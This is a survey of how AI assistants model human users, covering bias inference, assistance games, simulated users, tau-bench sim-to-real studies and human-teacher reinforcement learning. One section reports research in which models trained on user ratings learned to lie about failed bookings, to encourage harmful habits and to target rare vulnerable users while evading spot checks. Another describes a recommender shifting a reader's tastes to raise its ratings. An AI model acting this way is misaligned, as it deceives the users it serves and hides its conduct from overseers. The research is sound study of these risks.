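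In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, since a person who always chooses the worst possible action also plans consistently. They then tried adding one of two further assumptions: that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. Under the second, the observer can learn how the person plans from the tasks with known goals and use this to infer their goals in the other tasks.

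The theorem shows that any conclusion a machine draws about what people want comes partly from the designer's assumptions, but it doesn't show that machines can't learn what people want. In practice, the question is how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate derived exact conditions under which three standard models of behaviour, including the noisy-rational one, still lead to sound inferences when they don't quite describe the person. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

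### For and against a simple model

People's mistakes often follow a pattern, but the noisy-rational model treats them as random. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long work takes, but an observer who assumes only random error can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later than she did.

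Some patterns in people's choices contradict the usual mathematics. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A month later, some of the same people take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If a person discounts each day of delay by a constant factor γ, the first choice requires 110γ > 100 and the second requires 110γ < 100. No value of γ satisfies both, so under the noisy-rational model one of the choices must be an error, however reliably people make it.

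Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object more broadly that the formula describes one standard user who never changes. They argue that models of feedback should be *personal*, because an expert and a novice can judge different things reliably. The models should also be *contextual*, because a doctor checking a machine's medical advice will probably take more care than someone talking to a phone. Finally, they should be *dynamic*, because users learn about the system and their energy and motivation change.

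In the formula, the first objection means that b varies between people and, for one person, between topics. Fatigue makes b fall during a session, so the same answer should count for less in the second hour than in the first. A user who learns how the system reacts may start to answer strategically, which no value of b can represent.

Lindner and El-Assady offer a position and 18 research questions, but no experiment or replacement formula. They acknowledge that simple models persist mainly because they keep learning tractable. They also criticise the B-Pref benchmark, which adds simulated mistakes and skipped answers to artificial feedback, because its designers based these patterns on neither the cognitive bias literature nor human data. The added complexity therefore doesn't necessarily make the user model more realistic.

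Shah and colleagues found another reason to keep the model of the user simple. They trained a neural network to learn how simulated, biased demonstrators plan, rather than assuming it. Learning the bias worked better than assuming a wrong one. However, the network planned only approximately, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact calculation with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. This 2019 result depends on how well the network planned, so better networks could reverse it. Assuming the wrong bias can also be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues joke that if an assistant attributes the student's late nights to a taste for short-term pleasure, it might try to help by deleting her paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

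For many tasks, it makes sense to keep the simple formula and test how much the results depend on it. If an assistant would act the same way at b = 1 and b = 3, designers don't need an exact estimate of b. If it would act differently, they should first collect data on how reliably these users choose. But more data from the same users won't correct a wrong assumption about which options they knew of. An observer who sees someone take the stairs may conclude that she likes exercise, when she has never noticed the lift. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors of this kind can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

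### Helping before the goal is clear

An observer only has to estimate what someone wants, but an assistant also has to decide when its estimate is good enough to act on. The assistance game makes both part of one problem. Laidlaw and colleagues define it with these parts:

- a set of states S, and a set of actions for each player, A_H for the human and A_R for the assistant
- a set Θ of possible goals, where θ stands for the actual one
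- a probability distribution over the first state and the goal, p(s₁, θ)
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after both players act
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and a discount factor γ

The human's policy π_H(a_H | s, θ) depends on the goal. The assistant's policy π_R(a_R | h) depends only on the history h of states and actions so far. The two players together try to maximise

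J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

where E means the average over goals, chance events and the players' own random choices. An assistant policy that maximises J for one particular human policy is a *best response* to it. Such games go back to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and to work by Fern and colleagues, who called them hidden-goal Markov decision processes.

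A small case shows what a best response looks like. A user has goal A or goal B, each with probability 0.5. Help towards the right goal saves the pair 4 actions, help towards the wrong one costs them 6, and help has to come before the user's second step. If the assistant helps immediately, it is right half the time, and the expected value is

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1

Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the assistant should not guess. It waits, and the user takes a step that has probability 0.9 under goal A and 0.5 under goal B. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of A:

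P(A | step) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

Helping towards A now has an expected value of 0.64 × 4 − 0.36 × 6, or about +0.43 using unrounded probabilities, so the assistant should act. If the user takes the other step instead, the probability of B rises to 0.83 and helping towards B is worth about +2.33. Averaged over both possibilities, waiting for one step and then helping is worth 1 action, compared with −1 for guessing at the start.

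The deadline matters because, if the same help were still available after a second step and waiting had no penalty, the assistant would do better to wait again. The expected value of helping then is about 1.57. Asking the user would be better still, since if a question takes one action and the user answers truthfully, the assistant can save 4 − 1 = 3 actions. The assistance game therefore gives the assistant a reason to ask without a separate rule about being polite or careful.

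The calculation depends on the user model, which gives the probability of the step as 0.9 under goal A and 0.5 under goal B. A noisy-rational user with b = 1 would have these probabilities if the step were worth 2.2 more than the alternative under goal A and the same as the alternative under goal B. Suppose real users with goal B take the step 70% of the time. After the step, the true probability of A is only 0.56 and help towards A is worth −0.38, but the assistant still expects to gain 0.43 because its model uses 0.5. It should help towards A only if the probability of the step under goal B is below 0.6.

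So Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the assistance game. The assistant can learn the goal because the designer has assumed how goals lead to actions. The game also assumes that the user knows the goal from the start, which is truer of a builder with a blueprint than of a person still choosing a career. A best response is also hard to find when there are more than a handful of goals, and the AssistanceZero algorithm behind the Minecraft assistant only approximates one.

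### User models from cognitive science

Cognitive scientists have proposed alternatives to the noisy-rational model of the user that explain why people make mistakes. According to one family of theories, known as *computational rationality*, people make the best use of limited memory, attention and time. Thinking for longer leads to better options but uses more of these resources, so a person picks the strategy that best balances the two.

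Suppose reading all ten search results would lead to a page worth 2 points more than the first one, but the reading takes effort worth 3 points. Clicking the first result is then sensible. A noisy-rational observer would conclude that the person likes the first page best, whereas an observer who counts the effort would see that a summary of all ten might help. Counting the effort also predicts that the person will look further if reading becomes easier.

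Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that ideas like this could redefine many biases as good use of limited resources, and so provide the assumptions that inference needs, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach typically treats human thinking as well adapted to some past environment, which requires people's goals to match what evolution optimizes for, and they clearly don't.

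*Active inference* starts from what a person believes. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) introduces the theory to HCI. It describes a user as having a *preference prior*, a probability distribution over the situations the user would like to be in; a *forward model*, which predicts how the world will change after each action; and an *observation model*, which predicts what the user would then see or hear.

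The user imagines the possible futures after each action and scores them by how well they match the user's preferences and how much they would reveal about things the user is unsure of. The theory combines both scores into the *expected free energy*, and the user picks actions that keep it low. Researchers often describe this as avoiding surprise, by which they mean only unwelcome surprises, such as a body temperature of 35 °C.

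Active inference can explain why someone opens an unfamiliar menu and closes it without choosing anything. The visit was a good action because the user learned what the menu contains. In the basic noisy-rational model, the same visit looks like a mistake, since it took effort and achieved nothing. A system that interprets the visit as a way of learning could label its menus better instead of recording a lack of interest.

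Murray-Smith and colleagues present a theory without implementations, evaluations or results, and they list modelling effort, heavy computation and a shortage of software among the obstacles. The extra parts also create new ambiguity, because the preference prior and the forward model can explain the same behaviour, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function and planner can. For example, a user may avoid a button because she dislikes what it does or because she wrongly believes it deletes her work.

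### Users who think about the system

Users also form beliefs about the agent and may choose their feedback with its reaction in mind. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) sort user models into four levels by how much of this reasoning they include.

| Level | What the system assumes | Example: a music app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user behaves in a fixed way set in advance | Everyone skips songs longer than six minutes |
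| 2 | The user reacts passively, and the system learns a profile | This user likes jazz |
| 3 | The user plans, but treats the system as unchanging | This user searches for an artist to reach a particular album |
| 4 | The user plans, and expects the system to learn from what she does | This user skips a song she likes, so that the app won't fill the week with it |

At level 2 the app would interpret the skip in the last row as dislike. At level 4 the system's model of the user contains a model of the system, so Çelikok and colleagues call the user model *nested*. To interpret an answer, the system infers how the user expects it to react to each possible answer, and which of these reactions she would want. The nesting could continue with a user who knows that the system models her in this way, but each layer adds computation. Real users probably fall between the levels, because they adapt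 to some of what a system does and miss the rest.

Çelikok and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the game Twenty Questions. The player chose a secret word, and the program asked whether other words were relevant to it. The program treated the game as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. One version of the program had a passive user model and took each answer as a plain report of relevance. The other had an active user model and assumed that the player chose answers to steer the next question. For example, if the secret word is "violin" and the program asks about "piano", a player might say yes to steer the program towards instruments.

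Ten participants played with both versions, for 20 target words. They did better with the active model, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. Çelikok and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Its design somewhat favoured the active model, because the researchers told participants to help the program find the word as fast as possible, which encourages people to steer it. Someone rating films may simply report what she thinks, and a system that looks for a strategy in her ratings could misread them.

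### When the agent changes what people want

All of these models treat the user's goal as fixed while the agent learns about it. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They define a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, in which the person's current reward function is part of the state, so the agent's actions can change it.

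A hypothetical news app shows a reader either essays or gossip in each of two periods. At first, she rates essays at 5 and gossip at 4. A period of essays doesn't change her tastes, but a period of gossip does, and she then rates essays at 2 and gossip at 8. The table shows the total value of two plans, calculated in three ways.

| Plan | Ratings at the time | Judged by her original tastes | Judged by the changed tastes |
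|---|---|---|---|
| Essays twice | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Gossip twice | 4 + 8 = 12 | 8 | 16 |

An agent that maximises ratings as they come in will choose gossip, even though the reader initially preferred essays. It changes her tastes because doing so leads to higher ratings, although nobody programmed it to change them. An agent that looked only one period ahead would show her essays, because she initially rates them 5 and gossip 4. Carroll and colleagues find that a short planning horizon can reduce unwanted influence in this way, but only partly. Here, the protection would disappear if she initially rated gossip slightly above essays.

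Judging an agent's influence only by the user's original tastes would rule out changes that most people welcome, even though it seems to protect the user. Someone who finds violin practice dull at first may love playing a year later, but a tutor who followed only her first opinion would let her quit. An agent limited to actions that both her earlier and later selves would approve of might have almost nothing left to do. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either permitted influence that people wouldn't want or made the agent too cautious to be useful.

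Armstrong and Mindermann had found a similar difficulty in a different way. If an advertisement manipulates people into buying a product, they may now want it, or their wants may be the same and the advertisement may have led them to act against those wants. Both explanations fit the purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret by her own standards. This definition matches the intuition about manipulative advertising but is too broad, because an agent that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her reward function.

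They add that if a person makes mistakes, an agent that has accurate information about her goals and is designed only to help her achieve them does better by taking control of her decisions. They concede that their mathematics doesn't represent self-determination. A more accurate user model won't fix this, so a designer who wants users to stay in charge of their own choices has to add that to the agent's objective or restrict which actions the agent may take.

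## Experiments with simulated users

Reinforcement learning needs so much training that few projects could manage without simulated users. One adaptive toolbar trained for about 36 hours on a computer and at first offered buttons more or less at random, which few people would sit through. Simulated users also let researchers repeat a test under the same conditions, or study an assistant that gives dangerous advice without exposing real people to it.

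An agent can do well with a simulated user and still serve real people badly, as with the less accurate Minecraft builders.

### Who stands in for the person

A *scripted teacher* is the simplest simulated user. It has the true reward function and answers the agent's questions by a fixed rule, such as picking the better of two clips with the probability that the noisy-rational formula gives. Researchers can then check whether the agent recovered the right reward, which they can't do with people because nobody knows a person's reward function. But many learning algorithms assume the same formula that the teacher follows, so this kind of test shows that they work if people follow the formula, but doesn't test whether people do.

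A *cognitive model* adds human limits that psychologists have measured, such as how long people take to find a button or how their attention drifts. A *trained user agent* learns its behaviour from recordings of people or by trial and error. One of the Minecraft builders and many models of human partners in games learned from recordings.

The newest kind of simulated user is a language model instructed to play one. It can write the user's messages and rate the agent afterwards. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build one. Naous and colleagues trained a model to write the person's side of a conversation by swapping the roles in 384,000 existing conversations. In a system called Simia, one language model plays the user, the agent and the software around them, and it produced over 90,000 artificial steps from a handful of examples.

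### A toolbar and a user that learn together

In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) trained an interface and its user at the same time. The user's main task is to edit a game character in virtual reality to match a target. The character has five attributes, such as shoes and glasses, with three options each, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible characters. The toolbar shows only three items at a time. In the ordinary version, these are the options for one attribute, and the user presses "Next" to reach the other attributes. In the adaptive version, a learned agent chooses the three items.

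The *user agent* has access to the target. Its policy uses the toolbar and the current character to choose a slot. The pointer then moves there according to a fixed formula, taking longer for longer distances and missing about 4% of the time. A second formula, also from research on human performance, estimates how long a person would take to find the item and decide.

The *interface agent* sees the pointer, the current character, the contents of the slots and the user agent's earlier selections. It never sees the target. At each step the interface agent fills the slots, the user agent picks one, and the pointer moves. Both agents then receive the same reward:

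R = αE − (1 − α)(T_D + T_M) + S

E is minus the share of attributes that are still wrong, T_D is the time for searching and deciding, and T_M is the time for moving. S is 1 when the character matches the target and 0 otherwise. The weight α balances accuracy against speed.

Both agents start untrained. The user agent learns which items bring the character closer to the target. The interface agent gets more reward when it makes a needed item easy to reach. It isn't shown the target, so it has to learn to predict later selections from earlier ones. In one example, the user agent needed both the backpack and the glasses on the toolbar. When it took the glasses, the interface agent later offered the backpack again, but when it took the backpack, the interface agent offered shoes instead.

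This resembles the assistance game in the Minecraft project, except that the simulated builder there was finished before the assistant started training, while here both sides keep changing. Langerak and colleagues see this as an advantage over training on recordings. People change how they work when an interface starts to adapt, so recordings from the old interface describe behaviour that the new one will alter. However, two programs that learn together can settle on habits that no person shares. The formulas for pointing and searching limit this risk, but only for the aspects of behaviour they describe.

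The team then replaced the user agent with 12 people. Each participant used four toolbars, in an order set by a Latin square, and did 30 tasks with each. The first six tasks with each toolbar were practice. Two of the toolbars predicted the next item using standard machine learning methods, a support vector machine and a Bayes classifier, trained on more than 3,000 recorded interactions by six other people.

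| Toolbar | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.19 | 12.6 |
| MARLUI | 4.23 | 12.8 |
| Support vector machine | 4.40 | 12.8 |
| Bayes classifier | 4.12 | 11.8 |

MARLUI, an interface agent trained only with a simulated user, reduced the number of actions real participants needed by about a third compared with an ordinary toolbar, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that a policy can transfer from a simulated user to real ones, at least in a small task with a clear goal. However, it didn't save time, because participants spent about 3 seconds per action with MARLUI and 2 seconds with the ordinary toolbar. Langerak and colleagues suggest that participants had learned where everything was on the ordinary toolbar, whose order never changed. The simulated user didn't model this familiarity, and the interface agent wasn't rewarded for preserving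 it.

The MARLUI paper also concludes that its method is competitive with the two toolbars that learned from human data, because the differences were not significant. But a study with 12 participants could easily miss a moderate difference, and the Bayes toolbar had the best averages on both measures. That toolbar needed recordings from only six people, so simulation is easier to justify where such recordings don't exist, for example with a new kind of device.

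### Starting with a model of how people think

Many agents keep learning from their users after release. The first users get poor service because the agent has learned nothing yet, which engineers call the *cold-start problem*. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes training the agent on a cognitive model first, so that it has a reasonable policy before its first real user and can then adjust.

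Several kinds of model could simulate the user. Some represent how people learn from reward, using mathematics much like that of reinforcement learning. *Evidence accumulation models* represent a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches a threshold. Researchers fit them to people's choices and response times to estimate things they can't observe directly, such as how much evidence a person wants before deciding. *Cognitive architectures* are larger programs that simulate perception, memory and attention together. One, ACT-R, can imitate a driver who keeps to a lane or follows another car.

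In one project, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to send a limited number of phone notifications that encourage people to exercise. They had many records of people's runs, but no data on when people decided not to run or what a notification would have changed. They filled these gaps with psychological theories of memory and decision-making. The agent trained on the resulting simulation affected behaviour more than agents that ignored the user's situation. Their second project was a driving assistant that should intervene only when the driver is distracted, with ACT-R simulating the driver. In 2021, tests with people were under way for the first project and planned for the second, so neither project shows that the benefit of training in simulation carries over to real users.

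In the exercise example, the agent had to learn the effect of a notification, but the records didn't contain it, so the agent learned the effect that the theories predicted. If the theories overestimate how much a reminder helps, the agent will start out sending reminders at the wrong moments. It will then have to unlearn this with real users, whom the simulation was meant to spare from such mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's effectiveness depends on the validity of the user model. They add that such models usually describe an average person, and that an agent which influences how its users think may need further assumptions. They still expect an agent prepared for an average user to do much better than one with no preparation.

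### Training for a simulated user's approval

Language models let researchers simulate users who talk. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025) introduced RLPA, a method in which an assistant chats with a simulated user who has a hidden profile of traits and preferences. The assistant tries to infer the profile during the conversation. One part of its reward depends on how well its guess matches the real profile, and another on whether its replies fit that profile. A fairly small model trained this way outperformed larger commercial models, including GPT-4o, at personalised conversation.

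The hidden profile lets researchers score the assistant's guess about the user's tastes, which would be hard with a person. It also makes the task easier than the real one, because a simulated user's tastes are fixed and the program reveals them as part of following its instructions. People contradict themselves, want different things on different days and sometimes don't want to be profiled. CollabLLM, another project that trained an assistant on simulated users, later tested it with people.

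Simulated users can also expose a danger in the training method. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. A booking assistant told users that a failed reservation had gone through, and an assistant in therapy-style conversations encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted that encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. Filtering out bad replies during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

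The researchers designed some of these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same, but it does show that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit such users even when they are rare. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that the problem can also occur outside simulations.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) argues that people and AI systems should adapt to each other, and it tests a method for this, called BiCA, without human participants. An AI and a surrogate, a program that stands in for the person, have to navigate together. They can develop their own way of communicating, within a limit on how far each may change. Pairs in which both partners adapted succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted.

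These figures support the claim that two programs coordinate better when both can learn. They don't show whether people and machines do, because the experiment replaced the person with a surrogate. A surrogate practises for as long as its designers like, never gets annoyed when the other side changes its signals, and has no habits from earlier tools. Such habits may explain why MARLUI saved its participants no time. The hard part of mutual adaptation may well be on the human side.

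### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

Researchers can test how well a simulator represents people by giving both the same task and the same agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using tau-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. Normally, a language model plays an airline passenger or an online shopper, and the agent looks up and changes records. A program then checks whether the database ended in the correct state. The team replaced the simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States, who played the same customers in 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations. The team also ran 31 language models as customers, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

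They combined six measures into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D scores compare how simulated and real customers talk. D1 covers style, D2 how much information they give and when, D3 how they ask questions and express doubt, and D4 signs of frustration or a change of approach. Each score averages several counts. If a simulator has the value M on some count and people have the value H, the match is

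100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's. The match between the two rates is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and its success with real ones. The team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the gap at each level, and averaged the results. Eval compares the ratings that people and language models gave in a survey after the conversation. To see what score a perfect simulator could get, the team also compared the three groups of people with one another.

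| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| D2, information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| D3, questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 46.6 |
| D4, reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 44.9 |
| 100(1 − ECE), results | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.1 |
| Eval, ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 59.2 |

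DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the much smaller GPT-4o mini (72.1). Four models that their developers had trained to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

Most simulators made the agent's job too easy. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to supply names, order numbers and preferences before the agent asked for them. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode only when asked, got an error, tried again and couldn't say which order it was. This took the person eight messages, while GPT-4o needed three. When an agent picked the wrong reservation, a person twice wrote that it was wrong and added nothing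 more. GPT-4o apologised, said it was unsure and told the agent to go ahead with the wrong booking.

The agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It had lower rates with the four specially trained models, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, so the lower rates are not evidence that these models behave more like real customers.

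Language models also gave generous ratings. The survey asked whether the agent felt like a human representative, with the options no, partially and yes. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on this question, where the largest possible difference is 2, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get frustrated after mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that expressed doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

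The index needs careful interpretation. About 7 of the 16.7 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people come from style, which includes details that probably don't affect an agent, such as how often a customer uses dashes. The formula also gives rare behaviour a lot of weight. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and a simulator never does, the simulator scores zero on that measure. A simulator with a low index can still give accurate results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, yet its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. Calibration error is the first number to check when the only question is how often an agent will succeed.

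The human data also has limits. Participants were acting out a customer's problem, and someone who has really lost a flight may be less patient. The team also kept only the conversations that passed GPT-5's screening for poor role-playing. In a check against 51 conversations that a researcher had labelled, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones, so the human data may be missing some genuine but unusual behaviour.

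The success rates also depend on Tau-bench's automatic check. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, since an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund passes the check even though the customer doesn't get the money. Still, the difference between 63.6% and 77.8% is in how many conversations passed the check, and doesn't show how many more customers would have been satisfied.

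Zhou and colleagues still recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

### Newer simulators and real sessions

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) addressed the role-playing problem by using 351 real sessions. In these, 348 people writing in 23 languages had used agents to make things such as web apps, games and logos. Simulated users then worked on the same projects with other agents. Three of the six simulators used profiles of the user's goal, requirements and manner that a language model had extracted from the sessions. The comparison included newer models than the tau-bench study, such as Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

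Each simulator received three scores. *Ranking agreement* measures whether the simulated users' reactions ranked nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. *Population fidelity* compares overall patterns, such as how often users report bugs. *Trace fidelity* measures whether each simulated user kept to the original person's goal, requirements and style. The overall score is the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores' product, so one weak score pulls it down.

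| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Trace | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 with profile | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena (GPT-5-mini) | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with profile | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Luna with profile | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| tau²-bench (GPT-4.1) | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The simulator that behaved most like people overall wasn't the best at comparing agents. SimulatorArena's rank correlation of 0.67 corresponds to ordering about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents correctly, while Sonnet 5's 0.44 corresponds to about 26. A developer who used Sonnet 5 to choose between two of these agents would have picked the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

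Some of the failures also occurred in tau-bench. In one session, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results perfect. Another simulated user noticed that an image fell short of the 8K resolution in its profile and accepted it anyway, which the real user had never done. Terra put code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users. A person without programming experience had complained that an overlay wasn't updating, whereas Terra named the faulty line and explained how to fix it, which leaves an agent with much less debugging to do.

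The researchers also tested the measures by planting ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or an instruction to approve broken work, and checking whether the scores fell. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults, and the new set detected all ten. This comparison somewhat favors the new set, because a fault counted as detected if any one measure detected it, and the sets contain different numbers of measures.

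The team used the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index to separate normal groups of simulated users from groups in which everyone had orders to approve broken work. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The new measure of what users do in each message scored 1.00, but it did worse than guessing when half the group or less had those orders. Human raters who were shown pairs of conversations identified the faulty one only 56% of the time across all ten faults.

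These scores don't show whether the gap between simulated and real users has narrowed. Sonnet 5's 70 and DeepSeek-V3.1's 76.0 come from different formulas and different tasks, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues report no score for people on their scale, so it is unclear how far 70 falls below a human standard. The examples do show that newer models can still be too lenient and too helpful. Measuring any change directly would require running the newer models through the same 165 tau-bench tasks, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and comparing them with the people who have already done those tasks.

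## Laboratory experiments on teaching an agent by reward and correction

People who train an agent follow their own rules and may change them partway through, unlike scripted teachers. Researchers studied this mostly between the mid-2000s and 2020, and their findings led them to question how an algorithm should interpret praise and punishment.

### Teaching a robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. It had to combine flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could do alone at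 the end. Seventeen of the 18 succeeded.

The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate Q of the long-term value of each action a in each state s. After every action, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The formula treats each reward as feedback on what the robot has just done, but many participants used rewards to suggest what it should do next. The interface let them click on an object to show what a reward was about. For eight participants, fewer than half of these object rewards concerned the last object the robot had used. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, before the robot had done anything useful with it.

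The algorithm ignored which object a participant clicked and credited every reward to the robot's last action. Suppose all value estimates are still zero, the robot has just put down the spoon, and a participant gives the tray a reward of 1 to mean "take this next". The value of putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the tray stays at zero. The option to click on objects may have encouraged people to give guidance, so the counts don't measure how often they would try it with a plain button.

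Participants also praised the robot more than they punished it, with an average of 69.8% of their rewards being positive. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. The researchers propose an "undo" response, in which the robot would put an object back after a negative reward, so that punishment would work more like a correction.

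The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to become rarer as participants got used to the task. In interviews, participants said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even when the robot didn't react at once. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference. They were adjusting their teaching to a mental model of the robot that was correct on both points.

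In another 2006 paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that it could take guidance about its next action. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. The MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page also recommends that an agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object before picking it up, so that people can respond before it acts. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes an interface for this, with two buttons for judging what the agent did and two for judging what it signalled it would do.

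### TAMER: predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed that an agent should not add up praise over time as Q-learning does. An attentive trainer already considers the consequences of an action before judging it, so the agent only has to predict the judgement. Their method is called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". At each time step, the agent does the following:

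1. It adds up the feedback h that has arrived since the previous step. If there was none, it goes straight to step 4.
2. It divides the credit for h among recent actions, according to how likely each one is to have prompted the feedback.
3. It compares h with the feedback its model predicted, and changes the model to reduce the error.
4. It predicts the feedback for each action now available and takes the action with the highest prediction.

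People need time to react, so the agent has to divide the credit for each feedback signal among its recent actions. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that feedback comes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the event, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action is too recent to get any credit. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

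Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents and nine trained agents to play Tetris, using one key for praise and another for punishment. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. A method that learned without a trainer cleared 5 lines by its third game and reached 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually did far better than the human-trained agents, including one that cleared over 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Human feedback also gave the Mountain Car agents a fast start, and the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the 15 who had one.

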